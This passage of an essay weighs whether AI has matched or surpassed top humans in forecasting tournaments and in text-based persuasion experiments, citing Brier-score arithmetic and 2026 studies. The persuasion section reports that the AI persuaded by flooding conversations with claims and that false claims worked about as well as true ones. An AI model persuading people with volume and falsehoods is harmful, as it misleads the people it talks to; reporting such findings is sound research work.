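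Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) reports that AI systems held five of the top ten places, including first, while the cup was still running. The post, whose author works with an AI forecasting company, describes such tournaments as closer to exhibition matches than strict head-to-head tests, because the human entrants aren't necessarily the world's best and luck can decide a single season.

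Metaculus also runs a stricter comparison between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bots' average score per question against the professionals, where zero is a tie:

| Season | Bots' score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
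| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The latest difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.935). Four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot. On a different set of questions, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* also reports a tie between AI and forecasters chosen for their outstanding records. So Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has held so far, since AI has caught up with trained forecasters but has not meaningfully outperformed a team of them.

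A tie is what we would see if people and bots had both reached the ceiling. It is also what we would see if the bots were passing the human level on their way up, as chess programs once did. Scores alone make these hard to tell apart. A common measure, the Brier score, squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the best possible forecast is p, a forecaster who says q scores on average

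p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

A forecaster's expected Brier score, where lower is better, is the sum of an unavoidable part and a part due to the forecaster's own error. If an event's true probability is 70%, the unavoidable part is 0.21, and a forecast of 60% adds only 0.01. It would take about 340 such questions for the lead of a forecaster who said 70% over one who said 60% to reach twice its standard error (the typical size of a difference due to chance).

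That small difference could still be worth a lot. Someone who knew an event had a 70% chance of happening and paid 60 cents for a contract worth $1 if it did would earn 17% on average. FutureSearch, one of the startups, has made 6% since June on a $100,000 portfolio of bets, according to Hindustan Times. A developer at Preseen, another of the startups, turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months. The second case is famous because it is extreme, so it is weak evidence of the usual return, but profits like these suggest that forecasts can be somewhat more accurate than market prices.

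The value of p also depends on what a forecaster can find out. A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that the best human forecasters could judge events 300 days away as well as ordinary ones judged events 60 days away. So ordinary forecasters were far below the ceiling, and the best ones may be too. Bots still have obvious faults to fix, such as being unable to read some web pages, and Telling the Future takes this as a sign that they are not close to their own limit.

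The cup covers only four months, so it doesn't test forecasts over several years. It also doesn't test conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the stock market. Conditional questions matter more for decisions, and experts in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* think AI is still worse at them than the best humans.

### Persuading people

The evidence on persuasion gives less support to Narayanan and Kapoor. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues report four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, each person rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI system or a human persuader without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

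The human persuaders were skilled and had good reason to try hard. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of research and could win up to £1,000. The canvassers came from a fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations.

| Persuaders | Shift in opinion, in points | AI's lead |
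|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

AI therefore shifted opinions by about 13 points, more than 1.5 times as much as the debaters did. When 43 of the debaters returned after two practice sessions against the AI that had beaten them, it still shifted opinions by 4.1 points more than they did. In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence, and AI raised it by about 21 pence.

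In text conversations, then, even expert humans were well below the ceiling. It is less clear whether Narayanan and Kapoor's exact prediction failed. People lose nothing by changing a policy opinion, and giving away a few pence is only very mildly against their self-interest. Under the rules, human persuaders also could not paste in prepared answers, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting allows humans to use simple tools.

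Such tools might have mattered, because AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to about human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. It also made only about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from 37. Across all the groups, those who made more claims persuaded more, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. The tie between the best people and the best AI at equal speed partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor, but it doesn't rule out better 50-word arguments that these models failed to find.

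Based on the same numbers, adding more claims will probably soon stop helping. Tripling the number of claims added about four points, or 2.6 points per doubling. If that rate continued, another ten points would take more than 500 claims in one conversation. The AI's replies already totaled about 1,900 words, which take eight minutes to read at a normal pace, and the typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. Further gains would have to come from better arguments or more conversations.

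Most of the effect also fades. When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was not detectably different from zero. People who had talked to the AI about Save the Children no longer gave detectably more than the others. The researchers did not test whether repeated conversations would make the effect last.
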